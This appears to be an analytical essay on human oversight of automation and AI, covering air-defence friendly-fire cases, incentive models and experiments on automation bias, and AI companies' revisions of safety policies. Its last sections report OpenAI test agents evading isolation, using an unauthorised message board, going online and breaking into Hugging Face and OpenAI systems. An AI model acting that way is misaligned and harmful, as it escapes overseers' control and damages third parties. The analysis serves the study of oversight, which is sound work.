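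The fault in identification is harder to blame on poor incentives. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted signals meant to protect friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly" in the war, as they had in many training exercises. Pilots' lives depended on these signals, so the armed forces had strong reasons to want them to work. The board said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

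American air defence systems had already been required to operate under "positive human control" for roughly 20 years before Hawley's 2017 account, but he says nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Green found similar decoupling in civilian policies. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

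### What changed after 2003

The quickest and longest-lasting change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in that war, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

This rule has probably lasted because it doesn't rely on a tired operator noticing something odd. But it reduces one of the two errors by increasing the other. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission to fire at it, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

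The British also made changes that do not depend on a Patriot crew's judgement. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and adding a cockpit warning to the Tornado for any failure of its identification equipment. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The Army began work on all three, and developed new software to address the faults of 2003. It also tried out a larger command centre because it believed two people in a van could no longer run an engagement.

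When the Army tested these changes a few years after the war, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Soldiers had completed the scheduled training without reaching the standards it was meant to achieve. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, even though they resembled the ones the Army's board had blamed for the deaths in Iraq.

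By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system was not always right. Instructors taught crews how to question the system's classifications, and training included incidents like those of 2003. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Tests are meant to be hard, so these errors don't show how often crews would make such mistakes in war, but they do show that the problem persisted after the 2003 incidents exposed it.

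That is a problem for the incentive view, because the Army's mistakes had by then killed allies, prompted public inquiries and led to the loss of its authority to fire. A defender could answer that the Army had less reason to spend money on improving its crews' judgement once the Air Force controlled the decision to fire. This may be partly right, but it would mean that one safeguard had weakened the incentive to maintain another.

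### The *Gettysburg*

At about two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing at the fleet.

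The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes much of what remains. The data link that shared aircraft positions between ships and jets had failed repeatedly, and so had the system for identifying friendly aircraft. Several sailors told investigators about the frequent faults, but those on duty that night did not know the identification system was not working. The investigators attributed part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

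In both this case and the Tornado's, a crew treated missing identification as a sign of danger when equipment had failed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also found the *Gettysburg*'s crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

But automation was not the main cause. The captain decided to fire, and the investigators judged that he had enough information to know that he should not, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Although the ship was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. It had also been operating with reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots so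 that a helicopter could land.

People on the ship also failed to correct one another. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training together, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. It does not mention automation. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have protected the second jet, which narrowly escaped.

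The captain could make the same two errors as the Patriot crews, and a cruise missile might have killed many of his sailors. He therefore had an incentive to fire, but he and his superiors also had good reason to make sure that the identification system worked. Yet the group left the system's faults largely unaddressed, and word of them did not properly reach senior commanders. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet's commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

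The demand for a correction came from the aircrews, who had the most to lose. Accounts of the shootdown spread on social media, and investigators found that the crews were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing another one.

The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the shootdown. It also found that the identification fault affected other ships, spent more than $55 million to correct the ships' combat software, and began 15 training initiatives. It is too early to know whether the training will last better than the Army's did.

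Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 do not yet add much evidence. In one, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American jets in March, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a missile battery, may have fired the shots. If so, this was a pilot's mistake and has little in common with the Patriot cases. No inquiry into the incident appears to have been published.

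On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported two days later that the pilot was in good condition and the investigation was still open. Nobody can say whether trust in automation played any part until investigators establish what the attacking crew saw and what their equipment showed them.

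## Whether rewards keep people checking a reliable AI

Most people who check an AI system's work have more time than a Patriot crew and are not in danger. For them, checking is a chore, and whether they keep doing it depends partly on what they gain from it.

Let *R* be the reward a reviewer gets for catching an error and *c* the reviewer's cost of checking an output. Here *p* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, not the chance of a disaster. Let *d* be the chance that a proper check of a wrong output finds the error. A reviewer who cares only about the reward will check when *R* × *p* × *d* is greater than *c*.

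For one of the hospital's pharmacists, two minutes of work might be worth $2, and a proper check might find 80% of errors. The reward then has to be more than $50 if 5% of the orders are wrong, and more than $2,500 if 0.1% are wrong.

The reward need not be money. A pharmacist who stops an overdose has protected a patient and perhaps her own career, and she may value that at $500. On these figures, she checks every order until the error rate falls below 0.5% and then stops. By the tenth month, the pharmacists were rejecting only one order in 500, or 0.2%. She cares as much about each overdose as she did in the first month, but overdoses are now too rare for checking to be worth the work.

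If an error that gets through costs the hospital $50,000 on average, then even at an error rate of 0.1% each check saves it $40. That is twenty times what the check costs, so the hospital may still want the pharmacist to check, but she decides whether to open the chart.

A pharmacist also has to act on her own estimate of the AI's error rate. If she checks less, she finds fewer errors, so the system looks better to her than it is. Attitudes to AI matter too. In a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), people labelled data with AI suggestions, and those who were sceptical of AI were better at catching its errors.

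### Why better AI makes oversight dearer

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". A company might then sensibly delay adopting the AI, or use it without human checks and accept occasional failures. It might even choose a less reliable system to keep people alert.

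How bad the problem is depends on what the company pays for. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of $2,500 for each caught error would cost the hospital an average of $2 an order, because it would pay the bonus on only one order in 1,250. A $50 bonus at an error rate of 5% would cost the same on average.

The cost is far higher when pay depends on whether the finished order is correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain why in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A pharmacist who approves everything unread is already right 99.9% of the time. Checking raises that to 99.98%, a gain of 0.08 percentage points. To make that gain worth $2 of effort, the hospital must pay $2,500 for every correct order, or about $1 million a day for 400 orders.

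| Share of orders that are wrong | Reward needed | Average cost per order if the hospital pays only for caught errors | Average cost per order if it pays for every correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $2 | about $50 |
| 1% | $250 | $2 | about $250 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $2 | about $2,500 |

Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. They also consider other schemes, such as random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Even with these schemes, the minimum payment in their model grows without limit as errors become rarer, but possibly only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate *p* falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows fiftyfold but its logarithm only slightly more than doubles, so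 the general result is a much milder warning than the result for linear pay.

The model doesn't allow pay to fall below zero. If a hospital could fine a pharmacist $2,500 for each error she let through, it could give her the same incentive for very little money. But few pharmacists would take the job on those terms. Employees can also cover much smaller losses than their employers can, and no pharmacist could pay a fine that matched a $50 million disaster.

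Paying only for caught errors also stops working when errors are rare enough. Suppose one order in a million contains a fatal mistake, and a pharmacist reviews 12,500 orders a year. The bonus would have to be $2.5 million, and few people would read charts all day for a bonus they could expect to earn about once a century.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to catch them. If the hospital tampered with 2% of the orders, a bonus of $125 for each one caught would be enough, and would still cost $2 an order on average. Neither figure depends on how reliable the system is. The hospital would have to stop any planted overdose that the pharmacist missed.

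They tested the scheme on simulated reviewers, who respond to pay according to a formula, so the tests can't show how real people would respond. Planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, or pharmacists may learn to spot only the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected.

### Doing the work, handing it over or checking it

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can hand the task to the AI unchecked, hand it over and verify the result, or refuse the AI's help and do the task herself.

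In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so unchecked AI work is worth 3.1 to her on average. Doing the task herself is worth 4.5, less the effort it takes. If she is poor at spotting the AI's errors, checking its work is not worthwhile, and she hands over the task once the effort of doing it herself outweighs the 1.4 difference.

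Two such workers can behave very differently even if they differ very little and neither is biased or mistaken about the AI. One, whose effort costs 1.3, does every task herself, while the other, whose effort costs 1.5, hands over every task. A manager who expects care to decline gradually may therefore get no warning before it stops. The institution has more at stake on each task than either worker, and it gets about 7 from the second worker if she does the task but only 4.9 if she hands it over.

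If success and failure both mattered twice as much to the second worker, this stronger incentive would lead her to do the task herself unless her cost of effort exceeded 2.8. But Huang and colleagues find that strengthening workers' incentives or improving the AI doesn't always leave the institution better off.

Real people do seem to make less effort when the AI looks reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, so reduced effort does not always come with excessive trust.

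Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications to judge, with AI advice of varying quality. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account, in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and judged worse than those with low-quality AI. This behaviour might lead a company to prefer the weaker system.

### People with no reason to try

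Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little to gain by being careful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. About half had an automated aid that indicated when something needed their attention and what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right.

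The aid stayed silent during six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought it failed nearly one time in five, about three times the true rate. By the checking rule they should have checked more than the facts justified. But they were there to meet a course requirement, and a missed gauge cost them nothing. (With the aid they also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84 without it.)

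If the students only lacked a reason to try, giving them one should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) by making some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds.

The same approach did not work on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling may not have made them careful.

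The best support for the incentive view comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviewed studies of people using AI advice. Nine studies found evidence of automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used experts but gave them work unlike their own. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted one study twice.) The four studies that found no bias all used experts on realistic tasks.

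Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. That is a fair reason not to assume that a surgeon will behave like a low-paid online worker labelling pictures. But the experts also knew more than the online workers, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of knowledge from that of motivation. An experiment that changes only the reward can isolate the effect of motivation.

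### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, ran such an experiment with 180 people. Each had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted pictures. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or work out the picture themselves.

In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the value of her effort divided by the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 6p and solving a picture takes effort worth 1p, she should accept the AI's answer unless she is at least 17 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. It is therefore sensible to leave some of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, even for someone who knows exactly how good the AI is.

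Three groups of 60 worked under different pay schemes, each with the same maximum payout of £1.80. The first group earned 6p for every correct answer, however they reached it. The second earned 3p for a correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they chose to solve the picture themselves. The third earned 3p for a correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving a picture on which the AI was not confident.

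| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on pictures where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses greatly affected whether people accepted the AI's answer but barely changed how often they were right. Overall accuracy differed by about one percentage point, which is too small to mean much with 60 people per group. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven points on the pictures where human judgement was most useful, but it also made the task more tiring, and people finished fewer pictures.

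Many people offered the fixed bonus gamed it by choosing to solve the picture, collecting the extra 3p and giving the answer the AI had already shown them. Several said openly that they did this for the bonus, though some of the matching answers must have been honest, since the AI was often right. The scheme rewarded people for choosing to solve the picture, whether or not they solved it themselves, much as an oversight rule can require a signature without ensuring a check. Pharmacists paid for every chart they opened would presumably open many, but might not check them carefully.

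With the pictures in this experiment, nobody could gain by inventing an error. A pharmacist who earned $2,500 for each rejected order, however, would reject good orders unless somebody verified that the rejected ones were wrong. The hospital would have to pay for that check as well.

### Wrong advice with money at stake

The participants who saw distorted pictures could look again. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who had little to rely on except their memory and the AI. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

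In the second study, 812 people answered six questions each. Half could consult the AI. Half of each group gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

Without money at stake, people who could consult the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those who couldn't. With money at stake, the figures were 17% and 33%. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so access to the AI lowered accuracy almost as much with money at stake as without it. People asked for the AI's advice slightly less often when money was at stake, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4.

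People with AI and money at stake declined only 2% of the questions. By those figures, they lost about 6 cents a question, while people without the AI lost about 1 cent. They would have done better to decline every question, but they did not feel they were guessing. They rated their confidence at about 74 on average, compared with 38 for people who had to rely on memory.

Marcoccia and colleagues wondered whether participants had forgotten about the money, so in the next study they reminded 843 people of it before every question. The rewards then had a somewhat bigger effect. The gap in correct answers between people with and without the AI narrowed from 17 percentage points to 11. People with the AI also declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, though those without it declined 41%. In a final study of 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and putting money at stake raised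 the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

They cite similar findings by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied how accurate the AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

Ten cents is a small incentive, and the AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, unlike the reliable system in the hospital. However, a participant who had used a good AI for months might trust it even more. The results partly fit the incentive view, because people with something to lose relied on the AI less and did better. But most still followed it, and those who ignored it had only a vague memory of a film to rely on.

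### Not trying and not seeing

A reviewer can miss an error by not checking or by checking in a way that can't reveal it. Under the checking rule, a reward can make up for the effort of checking or a low error rate, but not for a check that cannot find the error. The pharmacist who checked a dose against the wrong weight had no chance of finding the error, so *d* was zero.

Less extreme cases are expensive too. If a check finds only 5% of the errors instead of 80%, the reward needed at an error rate of 0.1% rises from $2,500 to $40,000. Long reliance on AI may lower *d* by weakening the skills people need to spot mistakes.

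The two failures often occur together, since people skip checks that are hard to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also describes a study in which 223 healthcare professionals made simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice.

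Experts can also trust AI suggestions too much, even in their own speciality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

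Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. This is evidence against the idea that experts show little automation bias on realistic tasks. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so some radiologists may not have tried as hard as they would at work. But the experienced radiologists had no obvious extra reason to try, and they resisted the wrong suggestions much better, which suggests that the difference was due to ability.

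*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to separating effort from ability. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

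Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and commit to their own answer first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. People who design oversight often recommend the second arrangement because it makes people do the work before the AI can influence them.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Copying the AI would have given them no correct answers at the end, so they were overriding many of its mistakes. But in the last three blocks they were less accurate than people working unaided, and in the first block they were less accurate than the AI alone.

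Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help participants. On the last ten recordings, those who did so got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but participants often reached the right answer and then changed it to the AI's wrong one.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. In the last block, the researchers had paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. The participants who answered first lost confidence in their initial judgements before they lost trust in the AI, though those judgements had not got worse.

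The trial has limits. The AI's failure was faster and more complete than most real faults, and each block had only ten recordings. A doctor at a bedside could examine the patient for other evidence, which the participants and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. But real doctors are busier, and the faults they face may be subtler.

A reward seems unlikely to have helped the participants who answered first. Switching to the AI's answer saved them no effort, and it made sense given what the researchers had told them. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, it is right in only 20% of them, but a doctor who hasn't noticed the fall will keep switching. A bonus for correct diagnoses would give her a stronger reason to switch, because she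 would still believe the AI was probably right.

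## Whether AI companies' own conduct fits incentives or drift

The doctors in the heart-sound trial did not know that their AI had got worse. AI companies should be more likely to notice such a decline, because they employ people to look for ways their systems could fail. But they also gain more than almost anyone from moving fast. Defenders of the incentive view can expect the companies to take known risks for profit, while believers in drift can expect them to get used to danger, as NASA did.

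### Four mechanisms from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies' conduct fits drift. They compare these companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and argue that the same four mechanisms operate in both.

*Production pressure* comes from competition between a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think it has reversed the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to delay a release must show that it would be dangerous. This pressure is an incentive, and a defender of the incentive view would also list it first.

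*False assurance from prior success* is much closer to drift. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Inferring safety from past success is even less justified here than it was at NASA, which had at least flown the same kind of joint 24 times. An AI company's next model is usually more capable than any it has released, so its clean record covers only weaker systems.

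*Structural secrecy* means that the way an organisation divides up its work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody hides anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had got into the habit of handling minor faults without reporting them. In AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and different goals. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and complained that their companies put products first. Those complaints fit the incentive view at least as well, since an executive who releases a model despite hearing a warning does not lack information.

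Barkett and colleagues consider *erosion of independent oversight* perhaps the most advanced mechanism. AI companies write their own safety policies, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees did the FAA's checking. But "erosion" seems the wrong word, because AI companies started with hardly any outside checks to erode, whereas the FAA gradually came to trust Boeing. A company that has always assessed itself did not drift into doing so, and it has an obvious incentive to continue.

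Finding all four mechanisms in AI companies therefore would not show that drift is the cause. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full record of normalisation exists only after a disaster, and that what they describe would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly. Engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning at all. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat companies and governments as much the same.

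They also concede that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They answer that knowing about a risk does not prevent normalisation if the organisation stays the same, but add that this claim is easier to assert than to verify. The *Challenger* disaster gives the claim some support, because Thiokol's engineers had put their warnings in writing.

### A test that does not need a disaster

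Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test that anyone can apply now, using the policies that leading AI companies publish, and often revise, on how they will handle dangerous models. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new evidence about safety and qualify or strengthen its thresholds for action. If it is normalising deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and further entrench its allowances for what rivals do.

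A calculating company would also loosen its policy when a rival pulled ahead, because caution would then put it at a greater disadvantage. A revision that follows competitors is therefore evidence against learning, but the test can't show whether incentives or drift caused it. To tell, we need to know whether the company sincerely thinks the new arrangement is safe or knows that it is accepting more risk.

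### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. But protecting models from theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation for the industry.

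Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for a company to meet alone.

Only the difficulty with thresholds concerns evidence about safety. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Such uncertainty is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic treated it as one, adding the safeguards whenever it was unsure. But it lacked a strong enough case to persuade rivals and governments to do the same.

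The other two reasons concern other developers. Anthropic argues in the new text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

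By Barkett and colleagues' test, the revision looks more like a response to competition than to new evidence, although it anticipated what rivals might do rather than following a particular move. Incentives explain it better than drift does. Anthropic described a race in which a company that keeps a burdensome check loses to one that doesn't, and it declined to carry that burden alone. It still saw the danger, since it continues to publish the stricter safeguards it thinks the industry needs. Anthropic defends the revision by arguing that falling behind would be bad for safety because less careful companies would take the lead, which may be true but also suits a company that wants to keep up.

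Drift more plausibly explains the longer history of companies making allowances for competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also included such an allowance, though OpenAI promised to announce any resulting change to its safeguards publicly and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The table shows when each company said a rival's conduct could affect its safeguards.

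| Date | Company | What the policy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
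| February 2026 | Anthropic | It will adopt the stricter safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic's exception for emergencies became its normal arrangement in less than two and a half years. Barkett and colleagues would expect normalisation to produce this change, but a company that saw competition increasing might have taken the same steps deliberately.

Decoupling may also explain part of it. Someone at Anthropic, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressed that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, Anthropic changed its promise to match what it would have done anyway. Williams and Freund came to prefer this change to keeping a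 commitment that nobody would honor, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

### A threshold for automated research

Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

One Anthropic threshold that bears directly on delegation applied to any model that could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in detail how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that is met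 only when AI progress is about twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024.

Anthropic's change to its threshold is uncomfortably like NASA raising the amount of damage it would accept as the damage got worse. There is a more innocent reading, because Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model fell short of the old threshold. But an incentive to avoid crossing the threshold and a habit of moving it would produce the same result, and we can't tell them apart from the public record.

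In July Anthropic redefined the threshold again. Under the new definition, a model would not cross it if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much. Anthropic could therefore hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, if overall progress did not speed up. Anthropic designed the threshold to detect runaway improvement, so it is a poor guide to how much checking humans still do.

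The smaller revisions of 2026 were mixed. In April Anthropic strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, ask for outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show completely unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. This change could add a little to structural secrecy, even if it was sensible for security.

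### What OpenAI missed before the July attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To see what they could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It let the agents work on their own and relied on isolation to keep them harmless. They were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that agents got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of both companies' systems.

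This mainly involved trusting the agents. OpenAI had not asked them to make any important decisions, but it had put them in a position to do serious harm if the isolation failed.

OpenAI already had another safeguard that might have stopped the attack. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but OpenAI had not extended them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate what the monitors it had in July would have done, because it has improved the system since then.

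OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents going online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), those on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

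Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

The failure to connect these warnings is a good example of structural secrecy. It also resembles the Black Hawk shootdown, in which several people each had part of the information that would have prevented it. The decision on 27 June comes closest to normalisation, because staff investigated something abnormal and judged it acceptable, but one such decision does not establish a pattern. The missing monitoring does not fit Snook's theory very well either, because OpenAI had never monitored these tests in this way, so staff had no such procedure to drift from.

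Incentives help to explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything its agents did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. That would have been a sensible way to save money if it had judged the danger correctly, but it had not. It also had a lot to lose, because the agents could read 956 of its stored secrets. A larger penalty would have given it a stronger reason to monitor everything, but perhaps not to doubt its ranking of the risks.

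After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So the cause is probably not specific to OpenAI. Competition could have led both companies to take too little care, or both could have trusted the isolation of their tests too much.

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to investigate independently, and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the May observation or the June alert, which are better evidence of whether OpenAI had got used to warnings. For those earlier events, the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account, though it is fairly unflattering to the company.

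### OpenAI's revision of August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced stricter rules, having paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company now requires monitoring in all training by trial and error and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack, use tools. In June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, they have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

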